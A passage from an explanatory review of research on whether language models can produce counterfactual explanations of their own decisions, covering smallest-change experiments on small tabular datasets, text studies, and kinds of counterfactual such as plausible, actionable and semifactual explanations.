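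Some of this disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. On the yes-or-no decisions, guided prompting lowered validity for all seven models. Llama 3.3 70B's validity fell from 90% to 47%, while its average distance fell from 30% to 11%. Reversing a loan decision may require a new fact, such as a large debt, which a model can't easily add if it is only allowed to change the words it has listed. In a film review, replacing the listed words with their opposites is often enough.

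The effect of guided prompting also depends on how well the direct request already worked. In Kalyvas and colleagues' study, guided prompting improved validity in nine of the 12 cases where the direct request had succeeded at most 80% of the time, and reduced it in six of the other eight. Some of that pattern would arise by chance, since unusually high scores tend to fall on a second measurement. But it may still help explain why guidance lowered validity for six of the seven models on the one-sentence film reviews in Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' study, where five of them had scored above 90% with the direct request.

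The largest reported benefit of guided prompting is doubtful. Mistral Small's validity on arithmetic apparently rises from 0% to 74% in a fresh context, where no other model exceeds 10%. The table lists its validity as only 1% with the earlier conversation in view, yet every other model does better on arithmetic with the conversation in view than in a fresh context. Mistral's two figures may be in the wrong columns. If so, guided prompting raised its validity in a fresh context only from 0% to 1%.

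## What happens when a model is asked for the smallest change that works?

Studies of ordinary text can show whether a counterfactual works and how much of the text it changes, but not whether a smaller change would also have worked. Mayne and colleagues designed an experiment that can test this. When they simply asked models for a counterfactual, nearly all the replies were valid but changed far more than necessary. When they asked for the smallest change that would work, most of the replies changed too little to be valid.

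### Mapping the whole decision boundary

To find the nearest valid counterfactual for every input, the team built three datasets small enough to test in full.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Features | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year | age (17 to 96), education (24 levels) | 1,920 |
| House prices | whether a house costs more than $1,500,000 | area (500 to 10,000 square feet, in steps of 500), bedrooms (1 to 5), bathrooms (1 to 4), floors (1 to 4) | 1,600 |
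| Heart disease | whether a patient has heart disease | age (11 values), sex, systolic blood pressure (8 values), cholesterol (11 values) | 1,936 |

The datasets imitate real ones, but their rows don't describe real people or houses. Each combination of values appears exactly once. A template turns each row into a short written description, followed by a question with two possible answers.

The researchers first gave the model every description separately and recorded its answers. When the model later proposed a counterfactual, they looked up its recorded answer for that description and searched for the description nearest to the original that had the target answer. The counterfactual has to explain whatever the model predicted, so the predictions don't need to be correct.

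After the model made its original prediction, the researchers gave it one of two prompts. In the unconstrained prompt, they asked it to revise the data so that its answer would have been the other one, and listed the permitted values. In the minimal prompt, they asked for the smallest change necessary, so that the revision would "fall just the other side of your internal decision boundary". They also told the model that they would measure the change with Gower's distance (the average change per feature, as a share of that feature's range). Both prompts refer to "your answer", so they make clear that the model is explaining its own decision, unlike some of the requests in the text studies.

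Mayne and colleagues illustrate the difference with a 65-year-old whose education ended at sixth grade and whose income the model predicts to be below $50,000. Given the unconstrained prompt, the model changes the person to a 35-year-old with a bachelor's degree. This changes the prediction, but the distance from the original is 0.45, nearly half the largest possible. Given the minimal prompt, the model lowers the age to 55 and leaves the education alone. The distance is only 0.06, but the model still predicts an income below $50,000.

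The experiment covered seven models: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek R1 (32 and 70 billion parameters), Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. The DeepSeek models and o3 are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The other four had to reply with only the revised data, so they could not write out any working. Each model produced two counterfactuals for each of 5,456 inputs, about 76,000 in total.

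### Large changes that work and small ones that don't

The table gives averages over the seven models. Excess distance is calculated only for valid counterfactuals, while exact match is the share of all inputs for which the model found a nearest valid counterfactual.

| | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained: validity | 97% | 96% | 98% |
| Unconstrained: excess distance | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
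| Unconstrained: exact match | 8.5% | 0.04% | 0.09% |
| Minimal: validity | 36% | 20% | 27% |
| Minimal: excess distance | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Minimal: exact match | 18.1% | 12.4% | 14.4% |

Opposite corners of a dataset are a distance of 1 apart, so an excess of 0.36 means the average counterfactual overshot the nearest valid one by more than a third of the dataset's span. The most capable model, o3, was the clearest case. With the unconstrained prompt, all its counterfactuals were valid, but they overshot by 0.16 on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. With the minimal prompt, the overshoot fell to about 0.02 or less, but only 50%, 40% and 32% of the counterfactuals were valid.

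Averaged over all three datasets, exact match was 2.9% with the unconstrained prompt and 14.9% with the minimal one. The improvement in excess distance could be partly a selection effect, since small edits succeed mainly for inputs already near the boundary. But exact match counts every input, so its rise means the minimal prompt did produce more of the best possible counterfactuals, though still for only about one input in seven.

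The next table shows how each model did with the minimal prompt.

| Model | Income: valid | Income: exact | Houses: valid | Houses: exact | Heart: valid | Heart: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 50% | 32% | 15% | 10% | 32% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15% | 9% | 10% | 7% | 25% | 11% |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 11% | 4% | 13% | 12% | 34% | 19% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 10% | 4% | 21% | 13% | 25% | 17% |
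| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67% | 21% | 18% | 10% | 23% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 31% | 19% | 11% | 19% | 10% |
| o3 | 50% | 26% | 40% | 24% | 32% | 18% |

Just over half of the valid counterfactuals were exact matches, as were about nine in ten of those from DeepSeek R1 32B on house prices. Mayne and colleagues attribute this to overly cautious edits rather than precision. Such edits occasionally succeed because the input was already close to the boundary.

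General ability made little difference. Gemma, one of the weaker models, had the best exact match on income, and o3 was clearly ahead only on house prices. Reasoning before answering didn't reliably help either. DeepSeek built its 70-billion-parameter R1 model by training a Llama 3.3 model of the same size to reason, so comparing the two largely isolates the effect of reasoning. The reasoning version did better on house prices (21% validity against 10%), worse on income (10% against 15%) and about the same on heart disease.

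On the income data, both DeepSeek models found the nearest counterfactual less often with the minimal prompt. The larger model found it for 4% of inputs when asked to, compared with 20% when not asked.

### Where the models place their counterfactuals

With the unconstrained prompt, models often chose values at the extremes of the dataset. When o3 had to turn a house into one priced above $1,500,000, in 46% of cases it chose the largest house available, which had 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. On heart disease, 34% of its counterfactuals were at the maximum or minimum of the dataset.

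Suppose the original house has 3,000 square feet, three bedrooms, two bathrooms and two floors, and the model would classify it as expensive if it had another 1,000 square feet. That change has a distance of 0.03, while turning the house into the largest one has a distance of 0.64. The second counterfactual is true, but it would also be true of almost any other house, so the owner learns nothing about this one. A model can give such an answer even if it can't predict where its boundary is, as long as it can predict that it would classify the largest house as expensive.

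The models' answers were less extreme on the income data. To reach a prediction above $50,000, Llama often described someone between 30 and 50 with a bachelor's degree. These answers resemble a stereotype of a well-paid person more than a revision of the person in the question. Mayne and colleagues suggest that models don't go to the extremes here because income need not keep rising with age, whereas a larger house nearly always costs more.

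### Why uncertainty produces a trade-off

The researchers call this pattern a trade-off between validity and minimality. The nearest valid counterfactual would satisfy both demands, but when a model can't predict exactly where its decision boundary lies, a larger change is more likely to be valid.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose a model estimates the distance to its boundary with an error e, normally distributed around zero, and then adds a safety margin m. The counterfactual is valid if e + m is at least zero. The table shows the results for two models, whose errors have standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.02.

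| Safety margin | Validity | Mean excess distance, error 0.10 | Mean excess distance, error 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation short | 16% | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| None | 50% | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| One standard deviation | 84% | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Two standard deviations | 98% | 0.21 | 0.04 |

Both models face a trade-off between validity and closeness to the original, but it is much milder for the second. Better knowledge of the boundary would therefore improve both scores at once, and training might too. Wang and colleagues report that their *MACRO* method raised validity on text without making the edits larger.

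The calculation also suggests that uncertainty is only part of the problem. A model that aimed exactly at the boundary and overshot it as often as it fell short would succeed about half the time. Four of the seven models came close to or exceeded that rate on the income dataset, but none did better than 40% on the other two datasets. The models consistently underestimated how large a change was needed. The prompt may have contributed, because it has a whole paragraph on how to measure the size of a change and much less on making sure that the change works.

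The large changes also don't look like a sensible safety margin. If it was unclear whether another 1,000 or 2,000 square feet were needed, the model could have added 3,000 without also raising the number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors to the maximum.

### Does the result depend on the set-up?

Mayne and colleagues repeated the experiment with other distance functions, other wordings and more randomness. They tested the other distance functions using Llama 3.3 70B on house prices. The table gives each excess distance as a share of the largest distance in the dataset.

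| Distance | Unconstrained: validity | Unconstrained: excess | Minimal: validity | Minimal: excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gower | 100% | 0.41 | 10% | 0.01 |
| L1 with MAD | 100% | 0.14 | 13% | 0.02 |
| Scaled L2 | 100% | 0.10 | 12% | 0.0001 |
| Embedding distance | 100% | 0.58 | 12% | 0.13 |

The first row, for Gower's distance, comes from the paper's full results. The paper's comparison of distance functions gives different figures for this distance, but they match those for income and are probably there by mistake. With the corrected figures, the overshoot ranges from 0.10 to 0.58 and seems to depend more on the choice of distance, but the collapse in validity is the same in every row.

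To test whether the wording mattered, the researchers had o3 write 20 versions of each prompt and tried them, again with Llama on house prices. The scores hardly changed, and no version produced counterfactuals that were both valid and minimal. However, the versions only rephrased the two original requests, and none asked for something in between, such as a modest change that is very likely to work. The experiment therefore covers the two ends of the trade-off but doesn't show how good a compromise a user could get by asking for one.

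Both of these checks used one model on the dataset where the two prompts differed most, which is where the effect was most likely to show up again. The check on randomness covered every model and dataset. With the usual randomness switched on, average validity under the minimal prompt was 34% on income, 21% on house prices and 29% on heart disease, within two points of the original figures. The largest change for a single model was Gemma's fall from 50% to 37% on income.

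### Is the boundary unstable, or the arithmetic too hard?

The paper considers three things a model would need to succeed: a consistent decision boundary, the ability to compare distances, and the ability to predict its own answers.

If a model's answers changed with every small difference in wording, the model would have no fixed boundary to find. To test for this, the researchers gave Llama 50 versions of the income question, with randomness switched on. Its predictions were stable except in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of its invalid counterfactuals remained invalid under all 50 versions. Counting all the others as valid would raise Llama's validity on income only from 15% to about 22%, so an unstable boundary can't explain most of the failures, at least for this model.

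The second ability is easy to test separately. In each of 1,000 trials, the models received a house and four alternatives and had to pick the alternative nearest to the house by Gower's distance. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. o3 scored 100%, the other two reasoning models scored at least 98.7%, and the remaining four models scored between 58% and 72%.

Weak arithmetic may therefore have held back some models, but it can't be the main obstacle. Gemma had the lowest score on this test but the best exact match on income. The two DeepSeek models compared distances almost perfectly, yet about 90% of their minimal counterfactuals on income were invalid.

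### Do the models try to predict their own answers?

This leaves self-prediction. A model that could predict its own answers could try one candidate after another and stop at the closest that worked. Mayne and colleagues looked for signs of this in 30 randomly chosen reasoning traces (the working that DeepSeek R1 70B writes before it answers) from the house price task. The model compared the distances of several candidates but never checked whether its own answer would change. Instead, it often referred to the decision boundary of an external model that it could not examine.

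In one published trace, the original house has 8,000 square feet, one bedroom, four bathrooms and three floors, and the target is a price below $1,500,000. The model writes that larger houses and extra bathrooms generally cost more. It tries 500 square feet, rejects that as too extreme, and chooses 2,000 square feet, two bathrooms and two floors. The distance from the original is 0.41. The paper presents this as an attempt at a minimal counterfactual, but the prompt printed with it is the unconstrained one, so the trace is poor evidence of how the model handles the harder request for a minimal change.

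It is also debatable whether a model has to think about itself. The original question was about the price of a house. If the model answers whether a house of 7,000 square feet would cost more than $1,500,000 as it would in a fresh context, it has predicted its own behaviour without thinking about itself. The model goes wrong because it doesn't apply the original question to each candidate, or because it answers differently when it does. The traces show it relying on rules of thumb about which direction to move in, which don't tell it how far to go.

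The researchers then told the model to predict its own answers. Their prompt set out a six-step plan:

1. Propose a changed house.
2. Imagine seeing it in a new context and predict the answer.
3. Check whether that answer differs from the original one.
4. Move closer to the original if it does, or further away if it doesn't.
5. Repeat this for at least five candidates.
6. Choose the closest one that should work.

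Validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, which is about 30 more houses out of 1,600, and excess distance worsened from 0.025 to 0.033. The researchers noticed that the self-predictions were often wrong but didn't count how often.

In the published example of this experiment, the model has to bring the price of a house below $1,500,000. The house has 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and three floors. The model calculates that removing 500 square feet is the smallest change available. It fails to divide each distance by the number of features, but this doesn't affect the ranking. It then predicts, citing its "internal model", that the slightly smaller house would fall below the threshold, and stops. The plan required it to predict its own answer for at least five candidates, but it does so for only one.

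Mayne and colleagues say that the model generally followed the steps well. But if many traces resembled this one, the experiment tested a hasty version of the plan, and a model that actually worked through five candidates might do better. The result comes from one model on one dataset, so it doesn't settle whether models can't predict their own answers or just don't work carefully enough to do so. The researchers also leave this open, but they suspect that training is responsible, since it rewards models for knowledge of the world and never for predicting what they would answer in another conversation.

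*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that models overwhelmingly failed to predict what they would have decided in a different situation.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to forecast their own behaviour in nine kinds of test, such as how often they would give in when a user pushed back. The correlation between forecast and behaviour was 0.04, rising to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test items. When the models were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, their answers predicted their own behaviour just as well, with a correlation of 0.28. The models seem to have had some idea of how AI systems behave, but no detectable extra knowledge of themselves. Forecasting how often a behaviour occurs is different from locating a threshold, but a model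 that relied on general knowledge would fail to locate the threshold in the way that DeepSeek R1 did. Training may help, as *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found with models trained to predict how edits to a prompt would affect them.

### How much do small artificial datasets show?

One objection to these tests is that nobody needs a language model to price a house from four numbers. The datasets also give equal weight to every combination of values, including unlikely ones such as a 17-year-old with a doctorate or a 500-square-foot house with five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Averages over these datasets may therefore differ from averages over the cases people would ask about.

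Mayne and colleagues reply that simple datasets should make the task easier, so models that fail here will probably struggle with more complicated inputs. This is plausible, since all seven models overshot less on the income data, which has two features, than on the other two datasets, which have four. But it isn't certain, because an input with many features offers many more ways to cross the boundary, and some of them may be small and easy to guess. The experiment is strong evidence that these models couldn't locate their own numerical thresholds, but weaker evidence about decisions that depend on a single striking fact, such as a criminal conviction in a job application.

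The measures also don't distinguish near misses from larger ones. Suppose a model calls a patient "low risk" only below a blood pressure of 128. A reply of 129 is wrong but nearly as informative to a clinician as a correct one, yet it scores no better than a reply of 134. The test with 50 versions of the income question gives some indirect evidence of how common near misses are. A counterfactual that had only just failed would probably have succeeded under at least one of the rewordings, and fewer than one in ten did. Most of Llama's failures on income were therefore probably not near misses, but nobody has published the distances for the invalid counterfactuals of all seven models.

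### Has anyone repeated the test on newer models?

The seven models date from 2024 and the first months of 2025, and current models are far more capable. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the smallest-change test on models released in 2026. Among the seven, success was not linked to ability, which suggests that progress alone might not solve the problem, but seven models from such a short period are a poor basis for a forecast.

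*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* is the closest follow-up to the original experiment and has the same first author. It tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on tabular tasks that again included income and heart disease. It found that a model's explanation of one answer helped other models predict its answers to similar inputs. But the similar inputs came from the datasets, and the models never had to find the smallest change that would alter their own answer. This more favourable result doesn't contradict the earlier one, because an explanation can help an observer by identifying the features that matter without giving the threshold for any of them.

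*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (Garnelo and Czarnecki, 2026) provides less direct evidence about a 2026 model, Claude Opus 4.6. Garnelo and Czarnecki gave the model labelled points from 20 two-dimensional patterns, such as spirals and checkerboards, and asked it to label other points and state the rule it had used. For six patterns, both its labels and its stated rule fitted the true pattern. For four, the labels largely fitted but the rule didn't, and for the other ten neither did.

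Only the four mixed cases clearly show Opus misdescribing its own behaviour. In the other ten failures, the rule could still have been an accurate account of its wrong labels. In a separate experiment, Garnelo and Czarnecki found that Opus's accuracy fell as they added columns to the data, while the accuracy of eight conventional methods stayed level or improved. This resembles the difference between the two-feature and four-feature datasets in the counterfactual experiment, although Opus was learning a pattern from examples and the earlier models were relying on what they had learned in training.

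A current model with access to tools might not need self-knowledge to find the smallest change that works. It could send each candidate to a fresh copy of itself and read the answer, much as *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* proposes for detecting bias. Success would show that the model can search for its decision boundary, but not that it can predict where the boundary is without running those tests.

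### Why studies of text look more favourable

The results on film reviews seem to contradict this. Kalyvas and colleagues also asked for minimal changes, and the larger models' edits still changed those models' own verdicts most of the time. With the earlier conversation in its context during the edit, Llama 70B succeeded on 96% of reviews, with a closeness of 0.86 on a scale where 1 means no change. Validity and closeness didn't always conflict either. Asking Llama 8B to name the important words before editing raised its validity from 80% to 93.5% and its closeness from 0.70 to 0.86.

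One reason is that changing the verdict on a film review usually doesn't require finding a precise threshold. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" edits only one word but shifts the sentiment far more than is needed to change almost any reader's or model's verdict. Adding 500 square feet to a house is also a single small edit, but whether it changes the prediction depends on the particular model's threshold.

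The text results look much worse when exact amounts matter, as Dehghanighobadi and colleagues found with income descriptions and arithmetic. Both their study and the one with complete datasets tested Llama 3.3 70B. On income, 67% of its counterfactuals were valid in their study. In the study with complete datasets, 100% were valid with the unconstrained prompt and 15% with the minimal one. The inputs and prompts differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the important difference seems to be whether the model has to know a threshold, not whether the input is text or a table.

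The text studies also measure closeness to the original without testing whether a smaller change would have worked. A closeness of 0.86 doesn't show that the model had to change the other 14% of the review, which could be dozens of words.

Finally, "minimal" means different things in the two prompts. The prompt from Kalyvas and colleagues defines a counterfactual as an edit that changes the words or phrases crucial for classification. A model can follow it by reversing every important opinion in a film review and leaving the plot summary alone, which puts the new version well past the model's own decision boundary. The prompt for the tabular data asks for a result just across that boundary. The equivalent for a film review would be to ask for a version that the model would only just classify as positive. That version would probably be lukewarm, and to write it the model would have to predict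 how much faint praise is enough to change its classification.

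## How do the closest counterfactuals compare with plausible, actionable and other kinds?

The smallest change, such as one that makes a film review only just favourable, isn't always what people want from an explanation. A rejected loan applicant may want advice they can follow, and an auditor may want to know whether the model treats women differently from men. Researchers have therefore defined other kinds of counterfactual by adding constraints to the basic definition.

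### One loan application, seven kinds of explanation

Suppose a bank's model gives each applicant points and approves anyone with at least 25:

points = income in $1,000s + 3 × years in current job − age − half of debt in $1,000s

The applicant is 30, earns $40,000, has had the same job for four years and owes $8,000. The applicant's score is 40 + 12 − 30 − 4 = 18 points, so the model refuses the loan. The distance is 1 for each year of change and 0.5 for each $1,000 of change, and changes must be in whole years or whole thousands of dollars.

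| Kind | What it adds to the definition | Example | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest | nothing | six years in the job and an income of $41,000 | 2.5 |
| Sparse | as few changed features as possible | seven years in the job | 3 |
| Plausible | the result resembles real applicants | a past applicant aged 29 with five years in the job, an income of $46,000 and the same debt | 5 |
| Actionable | only changes the applicant can make | an income of $47,000 | 3.5 |
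| Causally consistent | the side effects of each change | four more years in the job, so eight in total, at age 34 | 8 |
| Diverse set | several counterfactuals that differ from each other | an income of $47,000, or $43,000 and no debt, or four more years in the job | 3.5, 5.5 and 8 |
| Semifactual | the answer must stay the same | "Even if you had no debt, the bank would still refuse." | 4 |

The closest counterfactual is true but would be bad advice. After two more years in the job and a $1,000 rise, the applicant would also be two years older and would have only 23 points. A causally consistent counterfactual accounts for this ageing. Each extra year in the job adds three points and each birthday removes one, so with no other changes the applicant would have to wait four years. Wachter and colleagues similarly suggest changing a person's income together with their career to keep the result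 realistic.

Plausibility and actionability are also easy to confuse. In *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, Menis Mastromichalakis, Liartis and Stamou (2025) call a counterfactual actionable if it changes only features that the person can change. The 29-year-old in the table is plausible, since such an applicant exists, but not actionable, because a 30-year-old can't become 29. Raising a teacher's income to $1 million would be actionable, since income can change, but a teacher who earned that much would be very unusual, so the counterfactual is implausible.

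### Constraints that conflict

Adding a constraint can never bring the nearest valid counterfactual closer, because it only removes candidates. Here, requiring the counterfactual to match a past applicant raises the distance from 2.5 to 5.

Diversity conflicts with closeness in a different way. One measure of diversity, which Aryal and Keane (2024) describe in *Even-Ifs From If-Onlys*, is based on the average distance between the members of a set. For m counterfactuals x₁ to xₘ:

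diversity = 2 / (m(m − 1)) × Σ d(xᵢ, xⱼ), summed over all pairs

If the direct route between two points is never longer than a route through a third, then d(xᵢ, xⱼ) is at most d(xᵢ, x) + d(x, xⱼ), where x is the original input. Averaging over all pairs shows that a set's diversity is at most twice its average distance from the original. The three options in the table have a diversity of 10.3 and an average distance of 5.7, and any set that diverse must have an average distance of at least 5.2. This limit may partly explain the close correlation between diversity and distance in the CEval benchmark.

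Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that no method can always give an explanation that mentions only changed facts and also guarantees a different answer for everyone who fits it. For example, if a bank lends only to people who have both a job and a clean credit record, an employed applicant with a bad record can learn that a clean record would have changed the decision. But a clean record doesn't guarantee a loan for everyone, because the bank would still refuse an unemployed person. Adding "and a job" would restore the guarantee, but the explanation would then mention something that hasn't changed, since the applicant already has a job. According to Amgoud and Cooper, nearly all existing methods give up the guarantee and describe a change that works for one person if everything else stays the same.

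### Why there may be no realistic counterfactual nearby

Even a perfect search can't find a small, realistic change if the model's decision boundary is in the wrong place. Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) studied this in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, using images, film reviews, and film posters paired with plot summaries. An encoder turned each input into a list of numbers, which served as coordinates in a space that a linear classifier divided into classes. From each point, a program moved towards the most likely alternative class, with fixed limits on the distance and number of steps.

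They sorted the results into three groups. In a supported flip, the answer changed and the new point was near real examples of the target class. In an unsupported flip, the answer changed but there were few such examples nearby. In the remaining cases, the answer didn't change. Two quantities helped to predict whether the search would succeed. One was the approximate distance from the original point z to the boundary:

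distance to boundary ≈ |g(z)| / ‖∇g(z)‖

Here g is the gap between the scores of the two leading classes, and ‖∇g‖ is how fast the gap changes as the point moves. The other measure was the distance from z to the 20th nearest example of the target class. The two measures together predicted success better than the distance to the boundary alone, and much better than the classifier's accuracy did.

Two classifiers can be equally accurate but differ greatly in how easily their answers change. On handwritten digits, two encoders whose accuracy differed by one percentage point had success rates 65 points apart. On film reviews, Gemou and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and retrained the linear classifier. Accuracy stayed the same to two decimal places, but the success rate varied by as much as 33 points. A loan applicant might therefore have a realistic counterfactual close by under one bank's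 model but not under another bank's equally accurate model.

These experiments used simple classifiers, not chatbots, and a point in the encoder's space need not correspond to any actual text or image. A failed search also shows only that the program found nothing within its limits. But the results suggest caution in interpreting a language model's failure to find a small, realistic change that leads to a particular answer. The model may be unable to predict where its answers change, or no such change may exist.

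### Do people learn more from close counterfactuals?

In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) tested whether closest or plausible counterfactuals were more useful to people learning an unfamiliar task. Players ran a zoo for aliens and chose how many leaves of five plants to feed them. The pack grew or shrank depending on its diet. The players didn't know that growth depended on plant 2, which worked only if the diet also contained one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four of plant 5.

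The game had 12 rounds. After every second round, players saw which choices would have given better results. One group saw the closest counterfactuals, while the other saw only diets from the model's training data, which was the study's definition of plausible. The researchers recruited 100 people and analysed data from 74 after excluding those who rushed or failed attention checks, leaving 40 in the closest group and 34 in the plausible group.

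The closest group ended up with larger packs, although the researchers had expected the plausible counterfactuals to help more. The difference was clear only in the last two rounds, at 0.69 and 1.10 standard deviations. The groups didn't differ significantly in how useful they found the explanations or how well they could name the plants that mattered, though only the plausible group named them better than chance. The closest counterfactuals seem to have helped people act well without giving them a better explicit understanding.

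The experiment is a weak test of plausibility, because every diet was possible in this world. The researchers built a dataset that covered all combinations and then trained the model on a small sample, partly so that the two kinds of counterfactual would differ. Diets missing from the sample were as realistic as those in it, so the plausible group got more distant counterfactuals without any gain in realism. The result is therefore better evidence that closeness helps than that plausibility doesn't help. Plausibility might matter more with loans or illnesses, where people know which combinations are absurd.

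People don't naturally write close counterfactuals, however. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) asked 42 computer science students to edit 50 handwritten digits that a neural network had misread, such as a 5 labelled as a 3, to help the network recognise them. Half the students were told to make the smallest possible changes. The researchers then compared the students' edits with those of four algorithms.

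The students made much larger changes than three of the algorithms. Those who had to make the smallest changes edited less than the other students, but still more than these algorithms. In a pilot with five people and 30 sketches, the network mistook a helicopter for a mushroom. Participants corrected this by adding rotor blades, while the algorithms changed a few pixels almost invisibly. The human edits also put the digits well inside the correct class. The network's average confidence in that class was 0.94 for the digits edited by people, compared with 0.33 to 0.66 for the algorithms' versions.

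Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer counterfactuals that resemble typical members of the other class, but their study measured what people drew, not which explanations they prefer or learn from. The algorithms could also query the network as they worked, whereas the students apparently got no feedback on their edits. A large, obvious change is sensible for someone who can't see where the boundary between classes is. By contrast, language models that had to make the smallest change typically changed too little.

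The two studies are compatible, since people may write distant counterfactuals but learn more from close ones. Neither finding rests on much evidence. Delaney and colleagues cite a survey in which fewer than a third of papers on counterfactual explanations included any test with users. They also describe a study of a simulated insulin adviser in which counterfactuals didn't improve people's knowledge and people followed the advice even when it was wrong.

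### Explanations that begin with "even if"

A semifactual describes a change that would not have altered the decision. In a good semifactual this change is large, whereas a good counterfactual alters the decision with a small change. For example, if a bank tells an applicant that it would have refused even a much smaller loan, the applicant learns that the amount probably wasn't the main problem. Semifactuals can also be useful after a good outcome. A farmer might learn that the harvest would be just as large with half the fertiliser. *Even-Ifs From If-Onlys* describes Kenny and Huang's argument that semifactuals are better for explaining good outcomes and counterfactuals for explaining bad ones.

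"Even if" explanations, or semifactuals, can leave people wondering what else determined the outcome. Aryal and Keane (2026), in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, developed a method that addresses this by adding another relevant feature. For example, it can tell a customer that even a request for $65,000 would have succeeded, because the customer has a fair credit score. Aryal and Keane showed 15 people 32 loan decisions, each with one semifactual that included the added feature and one that didn't, and asked which was more useful. People chose the one with the added feature 69% of the time for approved loans and 80% for rejected ones.

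In a second study, another 15 people compared two short semifactuals that changed the same feature, one by a large amount and the other by less. The method rated the one with the larger change as better, and people chose it 69% of the time for approved loans and 81% for rejected ones.

Both studies were small and measured preference, and it isn't surprising that people prefer to be given a reason. Neither tested whether people understood the model better afterwards, or whether they would have found a counterfactual more useful than either semifactual.

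### Different purposes need different constraints

Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues argue that the best kind of counterfactual depends on which of three purposes it serves. Someone who wants advice needs counterfactuals that are both plausible and actionable. Someone who wants to understand how a model treats real cases needs plausible ones, but restricting them to actionable changes would hide discrimination. Someone looking for security weaknesses needs neither restriction, since an attacker can leave fields blank or enter impossible values.

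Requiring counterfactuals to be actionable can hide discrimination. In the invented bank example, the model would have approved the same applicant at age 23, with the same job, income and debt. An auditor would want to know this, but a program that leaves age fixed would never report it. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues give a similar example in which an applicant would get a loan with another $10,000 of income, or with only another $1,000 and a different gender. Comparing the two counterfactuals reveals a possible bias that neither reveals alone.

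The choice of distance measure also depends on the purpose. A measure that favours sparse counterfactuals gives an applicant fewer goals, but it may require one large change where several small ones would be easier. An auditor might instead weight changes to income heavily and changes to gender very lightly, so that the search finds any effect of gender.

This argument rests on examples rather than findings about users, but it explains why a single ranking of the kinds of counterfactual would be misleading. The usual prompt to a language model asks only for the smallest change. It doesn't specify whether the user wants advice or an audit, which leaves unclear whether age may change.

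### Plausible changes to medical cases

*Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) asked six language models for counterfactuals that were valid, small and plausible. Each model first answered 150 multiple-choice questions from a medical exam. The researchers then chose another answer as the target and asked the model for the smallest realistic change to the case that would make that answer correct. Each request was a single message, so the model answered the rewritten question in a fresh context. Another model call scored the plausibility of the change from 1 to 5.

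In one success, a question asked for the right dose of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, for a 50 kg patient. MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, doubled the patient's weight, and its answer rose from 1,500 to 3,000 units, as requested. In one failure, GPT-4o mini had to edit a question about a man with inflamed patches in his bowel so that its answer would change. It changed the patient's sex to female but gave the same answer as before. The automatic judge gave this edit the highest score for plausibility.

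Only 228 of the 900 attempts (25%) met all the conditions. MedGemma succeeded in 63% of its attempts, and the other five models in between 10% and 25% of theirs.

| Why the attempt failed | Number |
|---|---|
| The answer didn't change as intended | 385 |
| The answer changed, but the edit was too large | 175 |
| The model restated the target answer instead of changing the facts | 104 |
| The output was unusable | 8 |

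The study's "counterfactual validity" is its overall success rate, which also requires the change to be small and plausible. If the 175 large edits all produced the target answer, validity in the usual sense was about 45%. No attempt failed for being implausible. The models could make realistic changes to a case, but often couldn't tell which changes would alter their own answer.

Medical knowledge wasn't enough to produce good counterfactuals either. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 answered 82% of the original questions correctly but produced acceptable counterfactuals only 10% of the time. But some of the requests may have been impossible. The target was the first option that differed from the model's answer, and when every finding in a case points to one disease, there may be no single realistic change that makes another answer correct.

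The plausibility scores are also doubtful, because no clinician checked them and both judge models were among the six being tested. Chance may have affected the validity results too, since the models answered with a fair amount of randomness. In another part of the study, adding a patient's race and sex to the start of a question changed the answer in 20% of comparisons overall, although the rates reported for individual models average 36%. Some of the successful counterfactuals may therefore have changed the answer for reasons unrelated to the medical edit. None of the six models is close to the best available in December 2026.

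### Actionable advice on loans and credit

Algorithmic recourse is advice on how to get a better decision from a model. In *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets*, Tabei (2026) had the language model GLM-5.3 suggest changes for people whom a separate classifier had turned down. The inputs were 100 people from each of four datasets about loans, income and credit.

The language model proposed five sets of changes at a time. A program discarded any that altered fixed features, used forbidden values or changed more than five features in total, and tested the rest on the classifier. The program then chose a promising or little-explored candidate and asked the language model to modify it further, up to 30 requests per person. The table compares two versions of this method with DiCE, an established program that searches for diverse counterfactuals without a language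 model.

| Method | Distinct valid options per person | Features changed | People with at least one option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, up to three changes per step | 75 | 4.2 | 395 of 400 |
| Language model, one change per step | 53 | 2.8 | 387 of 400 |
| DiCE | 21 | 2.0 | 398 of 400 |

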